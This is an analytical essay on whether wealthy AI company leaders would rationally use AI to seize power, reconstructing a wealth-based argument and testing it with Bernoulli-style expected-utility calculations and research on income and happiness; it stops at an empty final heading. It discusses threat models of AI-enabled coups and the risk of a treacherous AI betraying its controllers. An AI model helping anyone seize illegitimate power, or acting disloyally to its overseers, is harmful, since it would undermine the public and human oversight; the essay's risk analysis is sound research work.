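# Would AI company leaders who are already rich gain anything by seizing power?

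## The claim that rich founders have little to gain from seizing power

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have begun to ask whether the head of an AI company might one day use the company's systems to take control of a country. One reply is that the people who run the leading AI companies are already so rich that they would have almost nothing more to enjoy if they succeeded, and could lose everything they have if they failed. On this view, no sensible person in their position would try.

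Laid out as an argument, the reply has four premises:

1. The leaders of AI companies already have more money than they can spend.
2. Each further dollar is worth less to them than the last.
3. A failed attempt to seize power could cost them their fortune, their liberty or their lives.
4. What a seizure would bring them is more wealth, or else things whose value falls off in the same way.

So an attempt would be a bad bargain, and a leader who can count will not make one.

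This argument does not seem to have a standard published statement. People make it in passing, and the four premises are a reconstruction of what they assume. The closest to an explicit version comes from Daniel Filan, in episode 46 of AXRP, his podcast on AI risk research. Talking to Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Filan suggested that a company head who tried to seize power with AI could never be certain that the AI was loyal. Even a leader who was 95% confident would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of hastening a catastrophe, which Filan thought a poor prospect for people who seem, from the outside, to have "relatively cushy lives". He added that this was an impression, as he had never spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

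Davidson disagreed. He replied that a company that releases a powerful system has already accepted any risk that the system is treacherous, so a seizure might add little to the danger its leader already faces. Filan answered that someone planning a seizure would probably release the technology faster than was prudent. Davidson conceded this and said it offered some hope.

The exchange is almost entirely about premise 3. Filan describes a comfortable life and a way to lose it. The argument also depends on how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and on what they would gain by seizing power, but neither came up.

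### Leaders, fortunes and seizures

An AI company leader here means a founder or chief executive with real authority over a company that builds the most capable AI systems. Altman is one, as is Elon Musk, whose businesses include the maker of the Grok models. Filan and Davidson also wondered whether senior technical staff might be just as well placed to misuse a company's AI. The wealth argument covers only those staff who are also rich.

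Premise 1 is easy to support if "spend" means spending on oneself. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (May 2026) included a prediction that SpaceX's stock-market flotation could help make Musk the world's first trillionaire. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the three richest men in the world hold around $1 trillion between them. Other leaders have far less, but even someone with $1 billion that earned no return could spend about $55,000 a day for fifty years. The premise looks weaker if spending includes projects, because rockets and data centres can absorb any private fortune. A leader who cares about building them may have plenty of use for another $10 billion.

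Premise 2 is about marginal utility, which is how much better off one more unit of something, such as a dollar, makes a person. Ten thousand dollars might clear a nurse's debts, while a billionaire would not notice it. Hardly anyone disputes that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is richer. How much less is an empirical question, for which there is a formula, and the value is not necessarily zero.

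Seizing power means taking control of a state, or of decisions that bind everyone, illegitimately. Lobbying, political donations and holding a lawfully won office do not count, however much influence they bring. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of government removes the checks on the office, and adds the more speculative case of a coup by a company. The boundary is not always clear. In Venezuela, his main example of an executive coup, the process took years, and people could not say with confidence that a coup had happened until near the end. 80,000 Hours also distinguishes seizures from cases in which a few people gain too much power by becoming so wealthy that they can influence or bypass existing institutions. Someone who could do that lawfully might not need a coup.

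### Why the question arises now

Seizing power has always required helpers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, recalled the old saying that no person rules alone, because a dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or hold the army's guns and must keep enough people content to keep doing both. One of Davidson's examples is Ghana, where discontent spread so widely after a military coup that the new rulers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

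The historical record is reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI companies. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. There are even fewer precedents for companies. He cited the "banana republic" coups, in which a rich American firm arranged the overthrow of a poor country's government, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its own products on the state. An arms maker needs soldiers to use its weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to somebody else. It would also need all its competitors to join in.

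Advanced AI could change this. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could command a workforce without having to earn its loyalty. They list the heads of leading AI projects among the most likely instigators, along with heads of state and military officials. The danger they describe depends on AI much more capable than the systems that existed when they published in April 2025. Davidson says the change comes when AI fully replaces people, because people who are only assisted by AI can still refuse.

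Whether a few executives would want to seize power has become worth arguing about because a seizure may come to need almost nobody's consent. When it needed the consent of thousands, one person's wishes mattered less.

The same development weakens premise 3, since a plot with fewer accomplices has fewer people who might betray it. It also adds a new risk, the one Filan had in mind, that the AI itself might betray the plot. But we can still grant the premise. How likely an attempt is to fail and what the penalty would be are questions about security and law, and we can assume answers that favour the wealth argument because the dispute that matters is about the gains.

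### The estimates on record

One of the two sources of the best-known estimates is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary from a forecasting group. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI systems do not themselves take over. Their estimates would be higher if they included small cabals.

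The other is Davidson's guess of about 10% for any AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, which he gave in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He was thinking of the United States, and put the risk from existing political trends without AI at around 2%. His guess covers coups by presidents as well as company heads, so it is for a different event from the AI Futures range, and the overlap between the two is little evidence that either is right. Nathan Labenz, introducing the same conversation in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, noted that Davidson does not think anyone at a leading AI company is explicitly planning such a coup.

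Neither figure rests on an argument about motive. AI Futures offers its range as a set of guesses and doesn't argue for or against the idea that a chief executive would want to be dictator. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson based his figure on the speed of AI progress and the weakness of the constraints on companies and on the American presidency.

He came closer to discussing motive on AXRP, where he again gave 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up". He thought it quite likely that chief executives would want somewhat more power at the margin and would use AI to get it. But they might be unwilling to go as far as a flagrant act, or safeguards might be in place first, and an attempt might not work. He suggested two steps at roughly 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and settled on around 10%. He then wondered whether to go higher because the risks from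 the corporate and presidential routes add up.

This rough calculation gives some idea of how much the wealth argument would matter if it held. If rich executives would not bother to seize power, and we therefore cut the first step from 40% to 5% and left the second unchanged, the product would drop from 16% to 2%. That would greatly reduce the corporate risk but would not change the risk from the presidential route.

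The argument has to hold for every leader, though, not just for rich people in general, because one exception is enough. If five leaders each had an independent one-in-20 chance of being willing to seize power, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 23%.

### A fictional executive's reasons

The AI Futures scenario gives an invented account of why a chief executive might seek power, and money is not among his reasons. It assumes that he is power-hungry, leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is, and includes a disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. He founded his company in the hope of a grand future for humanity, with cures for cancer, fixes for climate change and maybe immortality, but he also likes being in control. He acts out of fear, because he expects the government to realize how important AI is, panic, and either take over his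 company, destroy it with regulation or misuse the technology. He has both noble and selfish motives for preventing this. Much later, as his popularity grows, he comes to believe that he has a special destiny to lead humanity.

The fictional character helps show where the four premises are weak, though he isn't evidence about actual executives. The wealth argument compares seizing power with the comfortable life the leader has now. But this character thinks the government is about to take away the part of that life he cares about most, so he could accept premises 1 to 3 and still judge a seizure worth the risk.

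The argument also assumes that a leader would weigh the odds and then make a single decision to take a large risk. Davidson finds it easier to imagine executives gradually drifting toward more influence, and Forethought's report raises the possibility that leaders would consider seizing power only once they had a clear opportunity. If so, a leader's lack of interest today is weak evidence about what they would do if the opportunity arose later.

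### Premise 4 and the three questions

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The commentary *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* appeared amid reports that Altman might receive OpenAI equity, worth around $10 billion by one account. Critics were sharing video of his testimony to Congress that money does not motivate him. The commentary argues that they had chosen the wrong complaint, because Altman was a billionaire even without the equity and the greater worry was power. The investor Paul Graham, who had worked with him, told a journalist in 2016 that "Sam is extremely good at getting powerful." But Graham was describing a talent, not a desire for power, much less a plan to do anything illegitimate.

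Altman's testimony matters here because the falling value of extra money is a poor guide to what a leader will do if that leader is not in it for the money. Premises 1 and 2 would both be true, but neither would matter. The argument would depend instead on whether the things the leader does care about also bring less benefit as one gets more of them, and on whether seizing power could supply them.

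Call a desire for something that more personal spending cannot satisfy a non-monetary motive. The usual candidates are control for its own sake, standing above rivals, the triumph of a cause, a say over humanity's long-term future, a much longer life and a place in history. Three questions test each of them:

1. Can money already satisfy it? If so, a very rich leader either has it or can buy it tomorrow, and premise 4 survives.
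2. Would a seizure satisfy it better than lawful leadership? The head of a leading AI company already has a large staff, the ear of governments and a hand on an important technology. A seizure has to add something to that.
3. Does it also give a reason not to seize power?

The fictional executive wants to see cancer cured. Wealth alone does not satisfy that wish, because money cannot buy a cure that does not exist. But running an AI company lawfully looks like a good way to pursue one, and a coup would add little unless somebody were blocking the work, as the character fears. A coup might also wreck the laboratories, hospitals and trade on which the cure depends. On balance, this motive is a weak objection to the wealth argument, except in the case of someone convinced that the authorities are about to ruin everything.

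A desire for control may lead someone to seize power, but it also gives them reason to worry about rivals who want control too. 80,000 Hours observes that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentrations of power because they might lose out to those rivals. Forethought's report similarly argues that leaders who cannot know in advance who would win have good reason to support strong protections, even ones that would bind them. How much this restrains a given leader depends on how confident the leader is of winning.

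## How the value of extra money falls, and what that implies for a gamble

According to premise 2 of the wealth argument, each further dollar is worth less than the last. Whether a gamble is worth taking also depends on how fast the value of money falls, and on how much success would add compared with what failure would take away. The calculations strongly favour the wealth argument if we accept their inputs.

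### Bernoulli's lottery ticket

Mathematicians used to value a gamble by its average winnings. By that measure, a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing was worth 10,000 ducats to anyone. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, objected in a 1738 Latin paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagined a very poor man who comes by such a ticket. Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both, so the difference must lie in what the money would do for each man.

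Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, so someone with ten times the wealth would benefit a tenth as much from one more ducat. Adding up these benefits gives a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of wealth brings the same increase in utility, the economist's word for how well off a person is. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then be worth as much as going from $50 billion to $100 billion.

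On this curve, even a fair bet is worse than not betting. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a coin toss, each ends up with either 50 or 150. Bernoulli valued that prospect at the square root of 50 × 150, or about 87 ducats, so each player loses about 13 by playing. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet loses only about 6. A bet of a given size is therefore less foolish for a richer player, because it puts a smaller share of the player's fortune at stake. Bernoulli wrote that someone who stakes an entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the prize.

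That is more or less the wealth argument, made nearly three centuries ago. It includes the condition that the whole fortune must be at stake, which people who make the argument in passing tend to leave out.

### The general formula

Bernoulli's curve is one member of a family. Economists usually write the family as

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption, u is utility and γ (gamma) is the curvature, the number that says how fast the marginal utility of money falls as a person gets richer. When γ is exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of c takes its place.

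Under this formula, the marginal utility of a dollar is c^(−γ), so a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next dollar by about γ%. If γ is 0, the value doesn't fall, and a billionaire gains as much from an extra dollar as anyone else. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and if γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter.

For values above 1, utility also approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so no amount of money can lift a person past a certain level. For values of 1 or less, utility keeps rising without limit, though it may rise very slowly.

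### Estimates of γ

One way to estimate γ is to ask people how happy they are and what they earn. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with six large surveys that together covered more than 50 countries from 1972 to 2005. They put the happiness answers on a scale of 0 to 10, allowed for age, education, marriage and employment, and found the γ that best fitted the remaining link between income and happiness. The individual surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). The estimate hardly differed by sex or age.

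The happiness scale stops at 10, so people near the top have little room to report feeling better. This could make money look less useful to them than it is. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it only moved their estimate to 1.24.

Governments also need a value of γ, because public projects take money from people today and benefit people later, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance, uses 1.0 and cites 1.3 and 1.5 among the plausible values. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, June 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommended raising the figure to 1.25. British estimates are 1.32 from wellbeing surveys, about 1.5 from how steeply income tax rises with income, nearly 1.6 from how national consumption responds to interest rates, and 2.19 from how much insurance people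 buy. Pooling these gives roughly 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommended a lower figure partly because several of the methods measure private attitudes to risk or saving, which may not match how a society should value money for richer and poorer people.

So 1 to 1.5 is a fair range for what officials would defend, though a few results fall well outside it. Hammitt (2026) cautions that every method of estimating how marginal utility depends on income requires strong assumptions, which people do not always recognise.

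None of this evidence comes from billionaires. Layard and colleagues dropped the most extreme 5% of income observations at each end, partly because they suspected measurement error, and found no clear relationship between income and happiness in the dropped observations. Four of their six surveys recorded income only in bands. The researchers assumed that anyone in the highest band had an income one and a half times the band's lower limit, so a billionaire in one of those surveys would have been recorded with the income of a comfortable professional.

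Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends weighting the costs and benefits of American regulations by income, but only between about $14,000 and $140,000 a year, because academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside that range. About 85% of American households fall within it. A 5% return on $100 billion is $5 billion a year, about 36,000 times the upper limit.

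Across an income gap this large, a small difference in γ greatly changes how much an extra dollar is worth. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth about 36,000 times less to the person with $5 billion a year than to the person with $140,000. If γ is 1.5, it is worth more than six million times less. Applying any of these numbers to an AI company leader is extrapolation, and there is no particular reason why the same γ should hold up to incomes that high. But the formula can still show what a person with given preferences would do.

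### The break-even probability

Suppose a leader is considering a seizure of power that will either succeed or fail. Write p for the chance of success. According to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the leader should work out the utility of each outcome, weight it by its probability and add the results. An attempt is then worth

p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure)

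and staying put is worth u(now). The leader should be indifferent when the two are equal. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking:

p* = (u(now) − u(failure)) / (u(success) − u(failure))

The numerator is what the leader would lose by failing, and the denominator is the whole gap between failure and success. So p* is the share of that gap the leader has already covered, and a leader who has covered most of it needs very good odds to risk losing it.

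For example, a leader might have $100 billion now, $100 trillion after a successful seizure and $1 million after a failed one. We use wealth as a stand-in for consumption. With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of utility. Going from $1 million to $100 billion takes five tenfold increases, and going from $1 million to $100 trillion takes eight, so p* is 5/8, or 62.5%. The table gives p* for other values of γ, and for a milder failure that leaves the leader with $1 billion.

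| Curvature (γ) | Value of the next dollar once wealth has doubled | p* if failure leaves $1 million | p* if failure leaves $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | $0.50 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 1.26 | $0.42 | 96% | 73% |
| 1.5 | $0.35 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 2 | $0.25 | 99.999% | 99% |

If these calculations describe a leader's preferences, the wealth argument is very strong. With the γ of 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated, a prize of a thousand times the leader's present fortune is not worth a 5% chance of ending up with only a million. Filan's worried executive, who is 95% confident that the AI is loyal, would narrowly decline the gamble at that γ but accept it with logarithmic utility. The overall chance of success would also be lower than 95%, because loyalty is only one of the things that would have to go right.

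A larger prize barely lowers the chance of success needed to justify the gamble. Utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so at γ = 1.26 even infinite wealth would lower the required chance only from 96% to 95%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but the prize would have to be $10^56 for a 10% chance of success to be enough.

Using wealth as a stand-in for consumption, if anything, overstates the gain from seizing power, because it assumes that $100 trillion buys a better life than $100 billion does. If someone with $100 billion already consumes everything they could want, the two fortunes are equally good and p* is 100%. Surveys of the very rich could test whether wellbeing levels off in this way.

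The exception is the first row, where someone with a γ of 0 would take the gamble at odds of one in a thousand. It is hard to believe anyone feels that way about dinners and houses, but a leader might feel that way about resources for some larger purpose, and already being rich would then do very little to deter them.

### How much is at stake

The results depend heavily on how much money a leader would have left after failing. With γ at 1.26, the threshold falls from 96% for a leader left with $1 million to 73% for one left with $1 billion. A leader who expects good lawyers, a divided government and a comfortable exile has less to fear from failure than the main case assumes.

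Prison or death would be much worse than being left with $1 million, but the formula breaks down for losses that severe. With γ at 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no prize could justify even a tiny chance of losing everything. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a road, because doing so carries a small risk of death. Bernoulli avoided the problem by counting a person's earning power as part of their fortune. Even a beggar would refuse 50 ducats to give up begging for good, he argued, so the beggar must own something worth more than that. By this definition, a disgraced founder who is free to start another company has more than their bank balance suggests, and one in prison may have less. The value we assign to failure is therefore a judgement, and p* depends on it.

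The required chance of success also depends on the leader's starting wealth. Someone worth $10 million, facing the same prize and left with the same $1 million on failure, needs a 12.5% chance of success with logarithmic utility and about 45% with γ at 1.26. The argument against gambling is therefore much stronger for a founder with $100 billion than for a senior engineer with a good share package, even though both are rich by ordinary standards.

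The falling value of money also does little to restrain a leader who moves in small steps. If a step risks 1% of the leader's fortune for a chance to add 2%, a leader with a γ of 0 would need a 33% chance of success, and one with a γ of 1 or 1.26 would need about 34%. Bernoulli likewise noted that the effect nearly disappears in very small bets, since a short enough stretch of the curve is practically straight. The falling value of money would therefore hardly deter the drifting executive Davidson pictured. But this holds only if the leader can back out of each step with little loss, which isn't the case if the steps could end in a treason trial.

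### Things other than personal spending

The formula depends only on consumption. Bernoulli himself saw a difficulty with this, writing that a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom will value that gain more than a poorer man would. He set such cases aside as very rare, which is reasonable for merchants and lottery tickets. But someone contemplating a coup may well want one particular thing that their present fortune cannot buy.

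Under logarithmic utility, the leader has already covered five of the eight steps between failure and success. But success might also bring something non-monetary, such as control or the triumph of a cause. If the leader values that as much as going from $1 million to $100 billion, which is five steps, success is 13 steps above failure instead of eight, and the threshold for the chance of success falls from 62.5% to 38%. If the leader values it four times as much, the threshold is 18%.

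A leader who is removed from the company after a failed attempt may also lose friends, a good name and any chance of furthering the cause. If that loss is also worth five steps, then in the first of these two examples the leader has ten steps to lose out of a total of 18, and the threshold goes back up to 56%. The size of these extra terms depends on what the particular person wants, and can't be worked out from an estimate of γ.

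HM Treasury treats health as an exception to the falling value of extra money. It applies a lower discount rate to health benefits, reasoning that extra years of life do not become less valuable as people get richer.

### A leader who expects to be ruined anyway

So far the leader could always stay put and keep the $100 billion. Suppose instead that the leader believes there is a probability q of being ruined even without making an attempt, perhaps by a hostile government or a rival who seizes power first. Staying put is then worth

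(1 − q) × u(now) + q × u(failure)

and setting this equal to the value of an attempt gives a new threshold of (1 − q) × p*. With logarithmic utility and q at 50%, it drops from 62.5% to about 31%. With γ at 1.26 it drops from 96% to 48%.

For high values of γ, p* is close to 100%, so the threshold is close to 1 − q and the leader takes whichever course is less likely to end in ruin. The size of the prize no longer matters. Such a leader might well seize power out of fear, though never out of greed. The steep fall in the value of money, which made the original argument so strong, does not prevent that.

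The fictional executive in the AI Futures scenario acts on a fear of this kind. But losing a company to the government need not ruin its leader. Suppose a leader sees a 50% chance that the state will take nine-tenths of the fortune, leaving $10 billion. With logarithmic utility, that lowers the threshold only from 62.5% to 56%. The threat of nationalisation hardly matters to the personal spending of someone this rich. If it drives a leader to desperate measures, it must be because he or she can't bear to lose something about the company other than the money.

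The danger also has to be one that seizing power would remove. A disaster that would ruin the leader with or without an attempt makes both options worse in the same proportion, so p* does not change. To the extent that the leader faces the risk of treacherous AI either way, the risk Davidson discusses in his reply to Filan, it is not a reason to hold back or to go ahead.

The formula uses the leader's own estimate of q, which may be badly wrong. People who spend their days worrying about competitors and regulators may easily arrive at a high estimate.

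### Do people choose this way?

In expected-utility theory, γ describes both how much a person enjoys extra money and how willing that person is to gamble. Freeman and Groom point out that the two coincide only if the theory is right. A happiness survey measures enjoyment of extra money, while a decision to seize power depends on willingness to gamble.

Economists' estimates of γ from risky choices vary widely. Layard and colleagues report a range from 0 to 10 or higher. Metrick's 1995 study of game shows found contestants close to indifferent to risk, while Cohen and Einav's 2005 study of insurance purchases put γ above 10. In the main example, Metrick's result would mean a threshold near 0.1%, and Cohen and Einav's would mean one indistinguishable from certainty. One problem is that each estimate needs many outside assumptions. Another is that people have to guess how much they will enjoy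 an outcome before they get it, and Layard and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that they often guess wrong. A leader might therefore seize power and not get the satisfaction they expected.

Kahneman also objected that Bernoulli's model depends only on how much a person ends up with, while people care about whether they got there by gaining or by losing. According to Michael James on Money's *Bernoulli's Model of Risky Decisions* (2013), a blogger's summary of Kahneman's argument, people tend to be more cautious than the model predicts, except when they are trying to avoid a loss, when they take more risk than it predicts. This probably strengthens the wealth argument for a leader whose company is doing well, since that leader has a secure fortune to protect. It may work the other way for a leader whose fortune has fallen from $200 billion to $100 billion, or whose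 company has just fallen behind a rival. The formula assigns the leader who has dropped to $100 billion the same threshold as one who has just reached it, but if Kahneman is right the two could behave very differently. Nobody knows how far any of this applies to a choice between $100 billion and a coup, because game-show contestants and people buying insurance have never faced that choice.

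## Whether the very rich get happier as they get richer

In the calculations so far, extra money always does a rich leader at least a little good. People who put the wealth argument casually often make the stronger assumption that money has a satiation point, a level beyond which more of it adds nothing to a person's wellbeing. If so, and if AI company leaders are past that point, they would gain nothing from a larger fortune.

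Psychologists and economists have used surveys to look for the point at which more money stops making people happier. Most of the dispute concerns household incomes below about $250,000 a year, for which there is plenty of data. There is much less data on people with large fortunes.

### The dispute over a plateau

The popular belief that happiness stops rising at $75,000 a year goes back to Kahneman and Deaton's *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). They analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey that questioned 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. The survey measured emotional wellbeing, which is how a person's days feel, by asking people whether they had felt enjoyment, worry, sadness and so on the day before. It also measured life evaluation, which is what people think of their lives, by asking them to place themselves on a ladder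 from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

Kahneman and Deaton tested whether wellbeing stops rising with income by comparing neighbouring income groups near the top of the range. People on $90,000 to $120,000 had more good feelings and fewer sad or worried ones than people on $60,000 to $90,000, but people on more than $120,000 did no better on these measures than the group just below them. Emotional wellbeing therefore seemed to level off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and the $75,000 figure is the midpoint of that band. Life evaluation kept rising, by about 0.23 of a rung from each group to the next.

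Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, then gathered more detailed data on how people feel during the day. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), he used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They sent in 1,725,994 reports, answering anywhere on a scale from very bad to very good. Average wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. The line was as steep above $80,000 as below it, and life satisfaction also rose without a plateau.

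Killingsworth thought that the studies that found a plateau had missed the rise because they used yes-or-no questions. Well over 80% of higher earners' answers in those studies were already the most positive possible, so the studies could not detect any further improvement. In his own data, only 5.5% of answers were at the top of the scale. His participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, though their incomes were distributed much like those of the country as a whole.

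Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed the phone data, looking separately at the happier and unhappier people within each income group. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 but hardly at all beyond that. They suggested that a high income may be unable to relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and clinical depression. In the middle of the distribution, the straight-line relationship held. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which the researchers had not expected.

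That last finding would weaken the wealth argument. If happiness rises faster than the logarithm of income, extra money loses value more slowly than Bernoulli thought, and γ is below 1. With γ at 0.8, the leader in the earlier example, who risked falling from $100 billion to $1 million, would need a 23% chance of success instead of 62.5%.

But the two bends in the line may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the joint team had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 paper without re-estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan removed the jump, he found no significant change of slope at any of the happiness levels the team had discussed. When he let the data determine the shape for the unhappiest people, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If there was any flattening,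 it came after $200,000, where there were few people to observe.

Other researchers have found a weaker link, or none. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* lists studies of American time-use diaries and a large German survey in which income and daily happiness were unrelated. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, a worldwide analysis of life evaluation, reports that the benefit of more income shrinks but never disappears. The same percentage rise in income went with the largest improvement at around $665 a year and with smaller improvements at higher incomes. This implies a γ above 1, consistent with Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26.

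There is no good evidence that life evaluation stops rising with income within the range these surveys cover. It is less certain whether daily feelings keep improving. Neither result is much evidence about a person with $100 billion.

### Surveys of people with fortunes

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with a wide range of incomes to two samples of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, who had answered a nearly identical life-satisfaction question in earlier surveys. According to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), people earning about $15,000 to $30,000 averaged just above 4 on a scale that ends at 7, and people earning around $100,000 averaged about 4.6. CBS News reported an average above 5 for people earning about $500,000. The wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6.

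Killingsworth concluded that the association between money and happiness "continues far up the economic ladder". The happiness gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners, so happiness does not peak anywhere near a middle income.

This is the most direct evidence against a happiness plateau among the rich, but it has serious weaknesses. Killingsworth published the paper himself, and IFLScience noted that it had not been peer reviewed. It also doesn't settle the original dispute, because nobody had asked the wealthy groups about their moment-to-moment feelings, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. The comparison covers only life satisfaction, and Kahneman and Deaton had not found a plateau on that kind of measure either.

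The sample of 49 is also very old. It comes from *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985), which surveyed people from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth more than $125 million. They were somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas, but an average from 49 people is imprecise. If they varied as much as the millionaires in the larger sample, sampling error alone would be about 0.3 points in either direction.

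The sample of 2,129 matches the first of two surveys that Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues analysed in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018). A market-research firm ran both surveys in 17 countries in 2012 and 2013 for a financial institution. Everyone in the first survey had at least $1.5 million, but nearly half had less than $3 million. Their median income was between $100,000 and $150,000, and about a third had incomes below $50,000.

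These incomes make the comparison hard to interpret. Killingsworth's participants on around $100,000 averaged 4.6, while the millionaires, whose typical income was not much higher, averaged 5.8. Income can't account for that difference. Wealth might, because $3 million in the bank provides security that a salary does not. But about 80% of the millionaires were married, most were men, their median age was 45 to 54, and three-quarters lived outside the United States. Married people in this survey were more satisfied than unmarried people with similar wealth, so the gap may partly reflect who took part.

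Everyone in the *Forbes* group had more than 15 times as much money as the median millionaire in the later survey, even before adjusting for inflation. If satisfaction kept rising with the logarithm of money at the rate it does between $20,000 and $100,000 a year, 15 times as much should add nearly a full point. Both groups averaged between 5.5 and 6, so they differed by half a point at most. This is a crude test, because the surveys are decades apart and people scoring near 6 have little room to score higher. Still, it doesn't support the idea that satisfaction keeps rising at the same rate from a few million dollars to a few hundred million.

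Comparing people within one survey avoids some of these problems. In the first survey Donnelly and colleagues analysed, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than those with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. People with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. For those with $15 million or more, the difference was 0.10 and could have been chance. Average scores for the wealth bands ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97. In the second survey, of 2,026 people with at least $1 million, only those with $10 million or more were happier than the least wealthy group. The averages ranged from 7.72 to 8.03 on a 10-point scale.

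After allowing for wealth, people in the first survey with incomes above $1 million were a little less satisfied than those with incomes below $50,000. In the second survey, income made no difference.

Donnelly and colleagues read their results as evidence that the curve "does not fully flatten out". That is fair for the range they covered. But the top band in their first survey was $15 million or more, so a founder with $100 billion would have been grouped with someone who had $16 million.

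They also found that people who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited or married into it. They classified people by the share of their sources of wealth that were unearned, not by the share of their dollars. If the finding applies to founders, they get a little more satisfaction from their present fortunes than heirs would, and so have a little more to lose.

All these surveys compare different people at one time, and happiness may lead to wealth rather than the other way round. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which happier people were more likely to finish college, win promotion and earn more. Lottery studies come closer to an experiment, because winners are drawn at random. In one study, 22 winners who had received about $480,000 on average were no happier than other people from the same areas. In another, 137 winners of around $200,000 felt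 more mental stress in the year they won and felt slightly better two years later. These prizes are tiny by a billionaire's standards, but the results suggest that a windfall raises happiness less than the gap in happiness between rich and poor might imply.

### No satiation, and almost no value

If Killingsworth is right that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income at every income level, then more money always adds some wellbeing, but another dollar adds almost none for a billionaire.

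In the phone data, median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling corresponds to about 1.2 points. If the same trend continued up to $5 billion a year, the return on $100 billion that we used earlier, going from $5 billion to $10 billion would still add 1.2 points. But a person with $5 billion a year would need an extra $100 million to feel the improvement that someone on $50,000 gets from an extra $1,000.

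The choice of graph affects which of the two facts people notice. On a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to each doubling, the line is straight and money seems to matter as much as ever. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* describes the same data on an axis of plain dollars, where happiness keeps rising but ever more slowly. Kahneman and Deaton warned that people often see a false plateau in dollar graphs. They preferred the logarithmic axis because people tend to notice percentage changes.

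A thousandfold increase in a fortune, as in the earlier example, is about ten doublings, which would add about 12 points out of 100 if the line continued that far. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, having a headache lowered people's positive feelings by about four and a half times as much as a fourfold difference in income raised them. A thousandfold increase is roughly five fourfold increases. So even if the benefit continued all the way up, which Kahneman and Deaton did not believe, their results suggest that taking over the world economy would improve a leader's days slightly more than getting rid of a daily headache.

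Premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on happiness levelling off as wealth grows. Even if more money always helps, a leader who risks prison for this improvement is making a poor trade. But in that case, the claim that rich leaders have nothing to gain is false as stated.

### Expecting more happiness than money brings

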